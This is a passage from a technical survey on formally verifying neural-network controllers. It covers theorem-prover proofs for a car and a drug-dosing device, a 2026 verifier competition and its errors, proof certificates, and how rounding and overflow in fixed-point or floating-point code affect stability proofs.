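The solver has to prove that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's output differs from −2s⁺ + s by less than 1.25. Call this difference d. When one substitutes it into the equations, the earlier positions, the velocity and the wind speed all cancel, and the position after the next step is

e − 2e⁺ + d + (the next wind shift).

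Its size is less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3. The next reading is therefore also within 3.25, so the property of the network applies again, and by induction the car always stays within 3 units of the centre line. Daggitt and colleagues carried out the proof in all four theorem provers. However, the model makes the controller's task easier by setting no limit on the car's sideways velocity, which would have to keep growing if the wind did.

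Their larger example is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and computes a dose from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Marabou proved that the current concentration plus the peak the new dose will cause never exceeds a safe limit. The theorem prover Rocq (formerly Coq) then had to show that the concentration stays below the limit at all times, however many doses follow.

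The proof is by induction on the number of doses. It assumes that the interval between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak, so the contribution of every earlier dose is already falling when the device gives a new one. After that, the earlier doses together contribute no more than they did when the new dose was given, and the new dose contributes at most its peak. Marabou has proved that the sum of these two amounts is safe. The height of the peak involves exponentials that may be irrational, so the property uses fractions slightly above and below them, and Rocq proves that these are valid bounds. The proof is about 1,200 lines long. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time.

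Both results are about safety, meaning that the system never enters a forbidden state. They don't establish stability, which requires the system to return to a target. The car could drift between the edges of its lane forever and still be safe, and a medical network that always returned a dose of zero would pass the check even though patients would get no treatment.

The same division of labour could prove stability if ψ were chosen for that purpose. In the toy loop, the solver could prove that the command lies between −0.3x and −0.2x for states between −5 and 5. Any function with this property, network or not, makes V fall by at least 19% per step. Such a property is harder to find by hand for a more complicated plant, whereas α,β-CROWN can check the decrease of V directly.

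The theorem prover accepts Marabou's verdict as an axiom, so anyone relying on the result must trust Marabou and the Vehicle compiler. Vehicle stores a hash of the network file with the verdict and uses the hash in Agda and Rocq to check that the file has not changed. The Rocq proof treats all quantities as real numbers. Agda's library has no standard real numbers, so Vehicle uses fractions in Agda, which is sound for ReLU networks because they only multiply, add and compare.

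### How large the proved systems are

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest whose organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. The largest network classifies images and has 138 million parameters, while the one in the Lyapunov benchmark has 275 parameters. The image tasks usually involve checking whether small changes to one picture can alter the network's answer, whereas a Lyapunov proof has to cover a whole region of states and include the plant and V as well as the controller.

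The benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, comes from the α,β-CROWN team. In each of its 80 instances, a tool must check whether the decrease condition holds in a random ring, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, around the target of a quadrotor moving in a plane. To avoid sines and cosines, the team replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so a proof does not cover the error in that imitation. According to the developers' descriptions, eight of the 13 tools attempted this benchmark.

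| Problem | Inputs | Network | Property | Time limit per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 275 parameters | Lyapunov decrease in a ring | About 27 seconds on average |
| cersyve | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | Safety of a controlled system | About 90 seconds on average |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 parameters | Limits on the network's output alone | 116 seconds |
| Example of Calafiore and El Ghaoui | 1 | 2 hidden units | Bound on running cost, which implies stability | – |
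| Medical device of Daggitt and colleagues | 5 | 192 hidden units | Safety for unlimited time | – |

The first three rows are from VNN-COMP 2026. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, the checks took between seconds and days. The properties cover only the advice for a given situation, not the aircraft's behavior over a whole encounter.

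The quadrotor network of Hegre and colleagues has 3,136 weights, within the range of the cersyve networks. But it takes 15 inputs, more than twice as many as any closed-loop problem in the table. Branch and bound is much more sensitive to the number of inputs than to the number of weights. Splitting each of nine additional inputs once would multiply the number of boxes by 512.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

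In the competition, a tool may answer that a property holds, produce a counterexample, or give up. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers then scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so the maximum total was 2,400 points.

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
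|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
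| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The last column counts both false proofs and violations reported without a valid counterexample. False proofs are far more serious because they can let an unsafe controller through, while the other errors only waste engineers' time. Agate's total is high, but its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. SobolBox can produce false proofs because it estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling, and its developer calls the resulting proofs unsound.

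The column may also miss some false proofs. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the claim of a violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. If every tool wrongly reports that a property holds, nobody notices. Two benchmarks help expose such errors. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary searches, and SAT ReLU encodes logic puzzles with known answers. For future contests, Ladner and colleagues plan to explore scoring tools against known answers where these exist.

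Rounding inside the verifier could also produce false proofs. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, although its theorems are about real numbers. PyRAT's developers say their tool remains sound despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not say this of its faster mode on a graphics processor.

Vibecheck came second with no recorded errors, and its developers had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write it over two months. This suggests that a good verifier no longer takes years to build. It also makes reviewing a verifier's source code a less attractive basis for trusting it.

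### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a verifier reports that a property holds, there is normally nothing comparable to check. A proof certificate records the steps of the verifier's argument so that a much simpler program can check them. That program will reject a false proof caused by a bug in the verifier's search, unless it has a bug too.

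For the toy loop, the certificate could list two boxes, from −5 to 0 and from 0 to 5, and the straight lines that the verifier used on each. The checker would confirm that the boxes cover the whole region and that each upper line is at least as high as the ReLU at both ends of the input range. Checking the ends is enough because, between any two of its points, the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line joining them. The checker would then add up the lines and confirm that the next state is at most 0.9 times as large as the current one. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose the boxes or the lines. For six state variables, the certificate could list many thousands of boxes, but the checker would handle each in the same way.

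Imandra, one of the four theorem provers that Vehicle supports, already has a verified checker that can import proofs from Marabou. NeuralSAT's developers have also published work on generating and checking such proofs. Daggitt and colleagues expect to connect certificates to Vehicle, which would turn the axiom about the network into a theorem. The medical proof does not yet use a certificate. VNN-COMP does not require certificates, though its organisers describe requiring them as a long-term goal.

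Certificates would also suit the aviation rules for qualifying tools. Developers could try to qualify only the small checker, as in the study of Kind 2 for NASA, and not the verifier, which has graphics-processor code and frequent updates. If the checker calculates with exact fractions, rounding errors in the verifier no longer matter, but rounding in the flight computer still does, because the certificate describes a network that computes with real numbers.

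## How much numerical error a stability proof can absorb

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN proves that the Lyapunov function V shrinks when the plant receives the controller's exact command π(x). The flight computer rounds, so it sends a slightly different command. If the difference is small enough, the state never leaves the proved region, but it might not reach the target.

### The error budget

The calculation uses the decrease margin κ, the implementation error ε, and the sensitivity L. The implementation error is the largest difference between the exact command and the one the running code sends, over all states in the proved region. The sensitivity is the most that V at the next state can change per unit change in the command.

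Suppose the verifier has proved that V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) wherever V(x) < ρ. The running code's command is off by at most ε, which changes V at the next state by at most Lε. Therefore

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + Lε.

In each step the controller removes at least κV, and rounding puts back at most Lε. At the edge of the region, where V is close to ρ, the controller removes about κρ. So the state can't leave the region if

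Lε ≤ κρ.

Applying the first inequality n times gives

V(xₙ) ≤ (1 − κ)ⁿV(x₀) + (1 − (1 − κ)ⁿ)Lε/κ.

The first term decays to zero and the second never exceeds Lε/κ. V therefore settles between zero and Lε/κ. Once there, it may rise or fall but cannot leave that range. Control engineers call this weaker property practical stability. Jobredeaux makes the same allowance for linear code by using a slightly smaller ellipsoid.

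Li and colleagues prove this result for any bounded disturbance. They treat the disturbance as an extra input to the verifier, which then checks the inequality for every combination of state and disturbance. If the disturbance is the command error, the same check confirms L. It also confirms that the next state stays inside the box despite the error, which the derivation above assumed. This adds one verifier input per command, or four for a quadrotor.

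The toy loop from earlier, with the plant x⁺ = 1.1x + u and commands limited to ±1, shows how the size of the region affects the budget. With V = |x|, L is 1. At x = 9 the exact next state is 8.9, so a proof for all states up to 9 can absorb a command error of 0.1. A proof for states up to 5 can absorb 0.5, and one for states up to 9.9 can absorb 0.01.

Using a single κ for the whole region also overstates the width of the band. For states up to 9, κ is only 1/90, so an error of 0.05 gives a band of 4.5. But below 3.33, where the actuator is not at its limit, V shrinks by 20% per step, and the same error gives a band of 0.25. It is therefore worth proving two margins, one at the edge of the region to show that the state stays inside and one near the target to bound where it ends up.

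### Rounding the command

Take the plant x⁺ = 1.06x + 0.1u and a network with two hidden units,

u = −2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x),

which equals −2x. The closed loop is x⁺ = 0.86x. With V = |x|, κ is 0.14 and L is 0.1.

If the computer rounds u to the nearest multiple of 1/16, the error is at most 1/32, so Lε is 0.003125. Dividing by 0.14 gives a band of about 0.0223. The state ends up within about that distance of zero from any starting point, as long as the command doesn't overflow.

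The state x does not go to zero. When |x| is below 1/64 (about 0.0156), the exact command is smaller than half a rounding step, so the computer sends zero. This range is the dead zone. Without control, x grows by 6% per step. A state of 0.01 grows for eight steps to 0.0159, where the command becomes −1/16 and pushes it back to 0.0106. The state then grows again, and the command pushes it back about every eighth step. In this sustained oscillation, called a limit cycle, |x| stays between 0.0103 and 0.0166, so the calculated band of 0.0223 is about a third too wide.

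The exact loop is asymptotically stable, but with rounding it is not even stable in the strict sense that Bof and colleagues define, because only the path that starts at exactly zero stays within 0.01 of the target. Whether this matters depends on the units. An attitude error of 0.02 degrees is harmless, although constantly correcting it will wear the actuator.

A weaker controller can also have a valid stability proof in exact arithmetic, but the same rounding affects it much more. If the network computes u = −0.62x, the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.998x and κ is only 0.002. Rounding the command to sixteenths then gives a band of 1.56, 70 times as wide as the stronger controller's. This is only a slight overestimate. A state that starts at 2 falls slowly to about 1.36 and stays near there, because each rounded command is just strong enough to cancel the plant's growth.

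### Errors that vanish at the target

The state can still converge exactly to zero if the error shrinks along with it. Suppose the command in the first example is off by at most c|x|. The next state is then at most (0.86 + 0.1c)|x| in size, so the state converges to zero if c is below 1.4. The command has size 2|x|, so it can be off by nearly 70%. In the dead zone, however, the error is the whole command, so c is 2 and the condition fails.

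Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, prove both kinds of result for linear plants. They train a ReLU network to imitate a model predictive controller, which chooses each command by solving an optimisation problem over the next few steps. The error is the difference between the two controllers. If the largest error is below a limit, the state converges to a band. If the error is also zero at the target and changes slowly enough from one state to the next, the state converges to the target. Rounding is a different source of error, but the first result only requires a bound, so it still holds if the sum of the two errors stays below the limit.

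Fabiani and Goulart tried this in simulation on six systems of masses connected by springs and dampers, with networks of 41 to 73 units. The largest error for each system ranged from 0.002 to 0.283, and the limits ranged from 0.47 to 1.78, so all six passed the first test. Four also passed the second. The other two performed just as well in simulation, which fits their warning that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

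The limits are generous more because of the plants than because of the networks. Commands in these systems lie between −1 and 1, so a controller that always sends zero is off by at most 1. Two of the limits are above 1.5 and would allow such a controller. That is reasonable for masses with dampers, which come to rest by themselves, but an aircraft that is unstable without control leaves far less room for error. Fabiani and Goulart calculated the largest errors exactly, but the limits depend partly on quantities they estimated numerically.

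Floating-point rounding errors shrink with the numbers being rounded, but the arithmetic can still fail the second condition when a network adds constants, as most do. The toy controller computes 1 − ReLU(0.3x + 1) + ReLU(0.3x − 1). In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum 0.3x + 1 rounds to exactly 1 when x is positive and below about 0.0000002, so the command is zero and x grows. This dead zone is far too small to matter in flight, but it makes a theorem of exact convergence false for the running code.

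### Sensors and stored numbers

Sensors also round their readings, and the controller multiplies that error by its slope. If the sensor in the first example reports x in steps of 1/16, the reading is off by up to 1/32 and the command by up to 1/16. The command is a multiple of 1/8, so it needs no further rounding. The band doubles to about 0.045. For a network with many pieces, the steepest piece in the region determines the bound on the command error.

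Many controllers also store numbers from one cycle to the next, and an error in a stored number affects every later cycle. The closed-loop state must then include the stored numbers, and the error budget needs a second term for the rounding in their updates.

Rounding can disable part of Feron's spring controller, which updates its second number by x₂⁺ = 0.01x₁ + x₂. If both numbers start at zero and the measurement stays between −1 and 1, x₁ stays between −2 and 2 while x₂ is zero, so each update changes x₂ by at most 0.02. A format with steps of 1/16 rounds anything smaller than 1/32 to zero. x₂ therefore stays at zero, and the controller works with only one of its two stored numbers, without any overflow or error message. In the 16-bit format discussed earlier, whose step is about 0.002, the update is still lost whenever x₁ is within about 0.1 of zero.

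*Synthesis of Minimal Error Control Software* (Majumdar, Saha and Zamani, 2012) compares two controllers for a bicycle. Both include an observer, a program that estimates the full state from the measured roll angle. The first controller uses the gains that standard optimal control theory recommends, and the second uses gains that score about 7% worse by the same criteria. With 16-bit fixed-point code, the calculated band has a radius of 0.5486 for the first controller and 0.0513 for the second. The paper assumes that the signals lie between −1 and 1, so the first controller's band covers more than half of their range.

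These radii may be too small to count as guarantees. Majumdar and colleagues multiply the largest error by the loop's L₂ gain, which limits how much the loop can amplify a signal's energy (the sum of its squares over time). That limit doesn't hold for peaks. Suppose an output equals the latest error plus the one before it, minus the one before that. Errors of size 1 can repeatedly push this output to 3, but its L₂ gain is only about 2.24. A safe calculation replaces the L₂ gain with the sum of the sizes of the responses to an error one cycle ago, two cycles ago and so on, which is never smaller than the L₂ gain.

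The comparison between the two controllers is still useful because the simulated outputs show the same large difference. Majumdar and colleagues use it to argue that designers should consider rounding when choosing gains. Their program searches for gains that balance performance against rounding error, and in most of their examples it cut the error to a quarter or less with little loss of performance. A designer could do the same for a neural network by including the band, Lε/κ, in the training score.

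### Rounding the weights

Rounding a weight changes the controller itself. If the gain of the weaker controller, u = −0.62x, is stored in steps of 0.25, it rounds to 0.5 and the closed loop becomes x⁺ = 1.01x. The state then grows by 1% per step, however precisely the computer does the rest of the arithmetic. Stability requires a gain above 0.6, so the original margin was only 0.02, and rounding reduced the gain by 0.12. The stronger controller is unaffected because its gain of 2 is a multiple of 0.25.

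The budget gives the same answer. The command error is 0.12|x|, which changes the next state by 0.012|x|, while the controller removes only 0.002|x|.

A more realistic case comes from Chaves, Bessa and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Digital Systems with MATLAB*. They describe a toolbox for DSVerifier, a program that checks linear controllers and filters in fixed-point arithmetic. Their example is a motor controller with three stored numbers, which die away without input if the roots of the polynomial

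z³ − 1.97z² + 1.033z − 0.0607

are all smaller than 1 in size. In a format with a sign, 2 integer bits and 13 fractional bits, the largest root is 0.963 and the check succeeds. With 12 integer bits and 3 fractional bits, the coefficients have to be multiples of 1/8. The roots that Chaves and colleagues report correspond to −2, 1 and −0.125, and the largest is now 1.309. Rounding the last coefficient to the nearest multiple, zero, would not help, because it gives a double root at exactly 1. Both formats use 16 bits, and only the position of the binary point differs.

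### Networks that solve an equation

In the implicit controllers of Calafiore and El Ghaoui, the hidden values are the solution of an equation, and rounding the weights can leave that equation without a solution. For example, the equation for a single unit, z = ReLU(0.9z + y), has exactly one solution for every input y. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.25 changes the weight from 0.9 to 1. For y = 1, the equation becomes z = ReLU(z + 1), which has no solution because z cannot be negative and, for any z ≥ 0, the right side equals z + 1.

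Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, give a test for this danger. The networks in question have a weight matrix W for which the smallest eigenvalue of

I − (W + Wᵀ)/2

is a positive number m. This guarantees exactly one solution and an iteration that finds it. If rounding changes W by ΔW, the eigenvalue falls by at most ‖ΔW‖, the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch a vector. So the rounded network keeps its guarantee if ‖ΔW‖ < m. For the single unit, m is 0.1 and the change is also 0.1, so the test fails by the narrowest possible amount.

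They tested the condition on a network with 100 hidden units, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The network's margin m was 0.227.

| Bits per weight | ‖ΔW‖ divided by m | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.36 | No convergence within 2,000 iterations |
| 4 | 2.66 | No convergence within 2,000 iterations |
| 5 | 1.25 | Convergence after about 1,730 iterations |
| 8 | 0.15 | Convergence after about 450 iterations |
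| Unrounded | 0 | Convergence after 424 iterations |

At five bits the network violates the condition but still converges, because the eigenvalue falls by less than the worst case and stays positive, at 0.045. However, the solver needs four times as many iterations. In image recognition this only delays the result, but a flight controller could miss its cycle deadline. When the network was trained with rounded weights from the start, even four bits worked, with a margin of just 0.006.

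The certificate also limits how far the solution moves. At eight bits the limit is 18% of the solution's size, and the displacement in tests was between a tenth and a third of what the theory allows. If each iteration adds an error of at most δ and otherwise multiplies the distance to the solution by r < 1, the solver ends up within δ/(1 − r) of the solution. This bound has the same form as the band Lε/κ, but it applies to the solver inside the controller instead of the aircraft's motion.

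These results keep the controller's output well defined, but m depends only on the network, not on the plant. An engineer would still have to convert the displacement into a command error and compare it with κ. The experiment used images and did not test a closed loop. Li, Leong and Chaffey leave open whether the guarantees hold for recurrent equilibrium networks, the related type that researchers use as controllers with memory.

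### Overflow

Rounding errors are small, but an overflow can cause an error as large as the whole range of the format. An 8-bit register with steps of 1/16 holds numbers from −8 to 7.9375. In the first example, a state of 4.1 requires a command of −8.2, which rounds to −131 steps, below the register's minimum of −128. Integer hardware usually wraps on overflow, which here adds 256 steps, so the register holds 125 steps, or about +7.8. The next state is then 5.13 instead of 3.53.

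The states after that are 6.01 and 6.77. For states between about 4 and 12, the wrapped command is −2x + 16 apart from rounding, so the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.86x + 1.6. It contracts as fast as before, but towards 11.4 instead of zero. A monitor that only checked whether the motion was settling would not detect the problem.

Saturating arithmetic replaces a value that is too large with the nearest one the register can hold. The command at 4.1 is then −8, and the next state is 3.55. The controller now brings back every state within about 13.2 of zero, except those in the small band around it. For the region |x| < 5, the proof can absorb a command error of 0.14 × 5 / 0.1 = 7. Saturation stays within that limit, with an error of at most 2, but wrapping exceeds it with an error of 16.

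Saturating the final command is not always enough, because an overflow can happen earlier, in a hidden layer. Hamadouche and Hussain (2026) studied wrapping inside a small transformer, a type of network best known from language models, in *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic*. The network classified MNIST digits with 89% accuracy in 32-bit floating point, compared with about 10% for guessing. They then continued its training with wrapping fixed-point arithmetic.

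| Bits | Accuracy with wrapping | Values that overflowed | Accuracy with hidden values kept small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.3% | 0% | 10.3% |
| 6 | 11.6% | 11.7% | 82.4% |
| 8 | 10.9% | 13.9% | 85.8% |
| 12 | 9.9% | 13.6% | 86.6% |

More bits did not help because the number format always gave the hidden values two integer bits. Their range stayed at about ±4, and each additional bit only made the steps finer. Training probably made things worse because it calculated its corrections as if values were never rounded or wrapped. At four bits nothing overflowed, but the steps were so coarse that the network lost nearly all information.

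The last column shows the remedy, in which the program calculates the mean square of the hidden values after each layer and scales them all down if it exceeds either the previous layer's mean square or a fixed limit. Scaling happens after the wrapping, so it can't restore a value that has already changed sign, but it keeps the inputs to the next layer small. This reduced overflow to about 0.01% of values.

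Hamadouche and Hussain call the mean square a Lyapunov function, but it decreases from layer to layer within one evaluation, not from one time step to the next, so it proves nothing about a plant. The study involves no flight. They did not try saturation, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain that simpler remedy would have achieved. An overflow rate of 0.01% may be acceptable for images, but in a controller that runs 1,000 times per second with 100 hidden values, it would mean about ten overflows per second. A flight controller needs either a proof that no value can overflow in the proved region or saturation wherever a value might overflow.

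### Checking fixed-point controllers automatically

DSVerifier can search for such failures in linear controllers. It translates the controller into C code with the chosen number format, including whether overflows wrap or saturate, and passes the code to a bounded model checker, which explores its behaviour for the first k steps. According to Chaves and colleagues, the stability check covers unlimited time because it examines the rounded coefficients directly. The checks for overflow and limit cycles cover only those k steps, so a controller that passes them could still fail later.

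*SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking of Fixed-Point Digital Controllers* (2014) searches for limit cycles by feeding the controller zeros from an arbitrary starting state and looking for outputs that repeat. It found one in a controller with 13 fractional bits, where four past outputs of 2 start an oscillation that continues without any input. The test lets overflowing values wrap around, so some of the oscillations it finds may come from wrapping rather than rounding.

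When the plant is part of the check, the verifier's own arithmetic adds another error. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) represents the plant in fixed-point numbers too, which introduces rounding that a physical plant does not have. The method therefore keeps this error separate from the controller's and gives the plant model at least as many bits as the controller. It accepts a controller if the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target within the safe set, which is the weaker kind of convergence derived above.

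The coefficient check requires a linear controller, so it cannot be used on a ReLU network. The budget Lε ≤ κρ still applies, because it depends on the controller only through κ and ε. The verifier that proved that V decreases supplies κ, but finding ε requires a separate analysis of every multiplication and addition in the compiled network.

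## Bounding the rounding error of the network that actually runs

The budget Lε ≤ κρ requires an ε that holds for every state in the proved region. If engineers compare the compiled network's commands with a more precise calculation on a million test states, the largest difference is only a lower bound on ε, because the worst state may not be among those tested. An upper bound has to come from analyzing the arithmetic, whose results depend on the order in which the program adds.

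### The order of a sum

The earlier sum of 100 million and 1 lost the 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The same happens in 64-bit arithmetic when 1 is added to 2⁵³, because the next number the format can hold is 2⁵³ + 2. Computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives the exact answer, 1.

Some verifiers guard against their own rounding errors with interval arithmetic that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If the verifier evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right, it places 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and the final result between 0 and 2. This range contains both the exact answer, 1, and the computed answer, 0. If the verifier does the subtraction first, nothing needs rounding and the interval contains only 1, so it is correct for the exact sum but misses the 0 that a left-to-right program produces.

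Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that this holds in general. If the running code always adds in the same order, and the interval calculation follows that order with the same precision and rounding, the bounds always contain the code's result. If the code may add in any order, for some inputs an interval calculation that correctly bounds the exact sum can miss a result that the code can produce.

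Every unit in a network starts with a sum, so networks have the same problem. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to add 64 products, too many to check. Szász and colleagues suspect that even finding the order with the smallest result is NP-hard, which would mean that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They also show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find that order.

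On a graphics processor, the order of addition can change with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. Flight code is much easier to analyse because a loop in a C program on a single core adds its products in the same order every cycle, provided the compiler settings forbid reordering. The analysis can follow that order, but it must also match the program's precision, because 64-bit intervals may not contain the result of a 32-bit program even when the order is right.

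The verifiers that suit stability proofs cannot easily follow the order in which the program does its arithmetic. α,β-CROWN builds its linear bounds backwards from the output, so it adds different numbers in a different order. Plain interval arithmetic can follow the program, but its bounds are too wide to prove even the toy loop stable. It therefore makes sense to have the verifier prove that V decreases for the exact network, and to use a cruder calculation to bound the distance ε between the exact network and the running one.

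### What the standard verifiers prove

The rules of VNN-COMP 2026 are good evidence that most current verifiers reason about exact real numbers. When a tool reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for evaluating networks. Ladner and colleagues explain that the input must meet the stated conditions exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not use that counterexample to penalise tools that gave the opposite answer.

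In earlier years the organisers relaxed the conditions by a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could both count as correct, because one tool could prove the original property while another found a violation of the relaxed one. The new rule prevents this, but still needs the category of near misses because a verifier's calculation and an actual run of the network can differ in the last digits. If the tools modelled the reference program's order of operations and rounding exactly, their counterexamples would reproduce exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that using a single reference program makes borderline results repeatable but does not determine which answer is right for other implementations.

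A tolerance of 0.0001 rarely matters for images, but it would matter near the target of a control loop. The decrease condition requires V to fall from one state to the next. Where V is already below 0.0001, it can't fall by more than 0.0001, so every state there would count as a near violation, however well the controller works.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT rounds its intervals outward to account for rounding error in its own calculations. Szász and colleagues' theorem shows that such intervals are guaranteed to contain the network's outputs when it runs only if they are also computed with the same order of operations and precision as the network.

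### Adding up the error layer by layer

Murray avoids having to follow a particular order by using a bound that holds for all of them. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding to the nearest number changes the result of an operation by at most one part in 2²⁴, apart from a minute extra error for products very close to zero. A sum of n products is then off by at most

((1 + 2⁻²⁴)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the sizes of the products),

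whatever the order. The first factor is about n × 2⁻²⁴, or 0.000004 for 64 products.

The method carries two numbers through the network. One is r, the greatest length that the vector of exact values in a layer can have. The other is D, the greatest distance between that vector and the one the program computes. Let s be the most that a layer's weights can stretch a vector, and a the same factor after replacing every weight with its absolute value. Leaving out added constants and the minute extra error, one layer changes the two numbers roughly as follows:

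r⁺ = s·r

D⁺ = s·D + (n + 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · a · (r + D)

The first term of D⁺ is the old error, scaled by the weights, and the second is the new rounding error. ReLU adds no error, because it does not round and never moves two numbers further apart. Smooth activation functions do round, so the theory does not cover them yet.

For example, suppose a network has the same shape as Hegre and colleagues' quadrotor controller, with 15 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and four outputs. In every layer, s is 3 and a is 6. The network has no added constants, and its input vector is never longer than 5.

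| Layer | Products per sum | Old error, stretched | New rounding error | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | 15 | 0 | 0.000029 | 0.000029 |
| Second hidden | 64 | 0.000086 | 0.000349 | 0.000435 |
| Output | 32 | 0.001304 | 0.000531 | 0.001835 |

So ε is at most about 0.0018. The calculation depends on the inputs only through their greatest length, so this result covers the whole region. The actual error is probably far smaller, since the bound assumes that every rounding adds to the error and that every layer amplifies it as much as it can. If the bound were too large for the stability budget, the designer could train the network to keep s small.

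The error formulas fail if a number overflows, so Murray adds a check for each layer. The absolute value of each product must be less than the largest number in the format. The absolute values of the products in any sum, plus an allowance for rounding and for the added constant, must also total less than that number. The check uses D from the previous layer, and the current layer's D is valid only if the check succeeds, so the calculation alternates between checking a layer and computing its D. In the invented network no sum exceeds about 135, which is far below the limits of about 3 × 10³⁸ for 32-bit numbers and 65,504 for the standard 16-bit format.

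### What the guarantee costs

Murray developed these bounds for classifiers, networks that score each possible class and pick the highest. Certifying an image means proving that no input within a set distance of it changes the network's choice. The usual method calculates how fast the winning score's lead can shrink as the input changes, and certifies the image if the lead is large enough. This works for the exact network, but the running one has no such rate because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore also subtracts two rounding error bounds from the lead, one for the original image and one for the changed image.

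The certificates need this correction in principle. An earlier certifier by Tobler and others has a formal proof and calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. Yet for each of three ordinary image networks, Murray found 30 cases in which the certifier certified an image although the running network classified a nearby one differently. The distances were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances people normally use, 0.141 to 0.3, a search through the test images found no false certificate. The search could have missed some, but the problem seems to be very small for ordinary networks. Murray shows, as do Szász and colleagues, that someone who deliberately alters the weights can make a network run differently from its verified version, so developers also have to control where the weights come from.

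The new check certifies fewer images, because it has to allow for rounding. The table gives the percentage of test cases that the network both classifies correctly and has a certificate for:

| Task | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit, worst-case bounds | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| Handwriting, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
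| Handwriting, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and replaced some worst-case sizes of hidden values with measured ones. Each measurement covers the neighbourhood of one input, so an engineer would have to repeat it across the whole region for a controller.

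The large loss on colour photographs comes from the task, because the 62-class handwriting network has the same architecture and loses less than one point. A colour photograph has 3,072 input numbers, and the rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector, so a controller with 15 inputs should be less affected. Precision matters more, because the guarantee causes no loss in 64-bit arithmetic, while the method certifies no images in 16-bit arithmetic.

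Only part of this rests on a machine-checked proof. Murray proved every numbered result of the theory in Rocq, adding as axioms only standard facts about stretch factors. The Rocq proof covers left-to-right addition, although the underlying formula holds for any order. The percentages come from a separate certifier, a Python program of about 2,000 lines that nobody has proved correct. Murray compared its exact-arithmetic part with Tobler's verified certifier on three networks, got identical results, and audited the rest by hand. Using an ε from this program would mean adding the program to the trusted base.

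Calculating the stretch factors in exact fractions takes tens of hours for the colour-photograph network. The new program uses 64-bit arithmetic, tracks its own rounding errors and finishes in about 20 seconds. Murray also compared it with ERAN, an older verifier that allows for rounding in the network. ERAN adds an allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances build up quickly. On the 47-class handwriting task, ERAN's share of certified and correct images fell from 54.54% to 0.69%, even in a version that underestimated the rounding.

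### Checking the C code itself

An engineer could instead give the network's C code to a software verifier, which models the program's arithmetic bit by bit. This needs no separate ε, because the tool checks the property on the code. The engineer writes the permitted inputs as an assumption and the required result as an assertion, much like the contracts on the elevator limiter. The tool then searches for a permitted input that violates the assertion.

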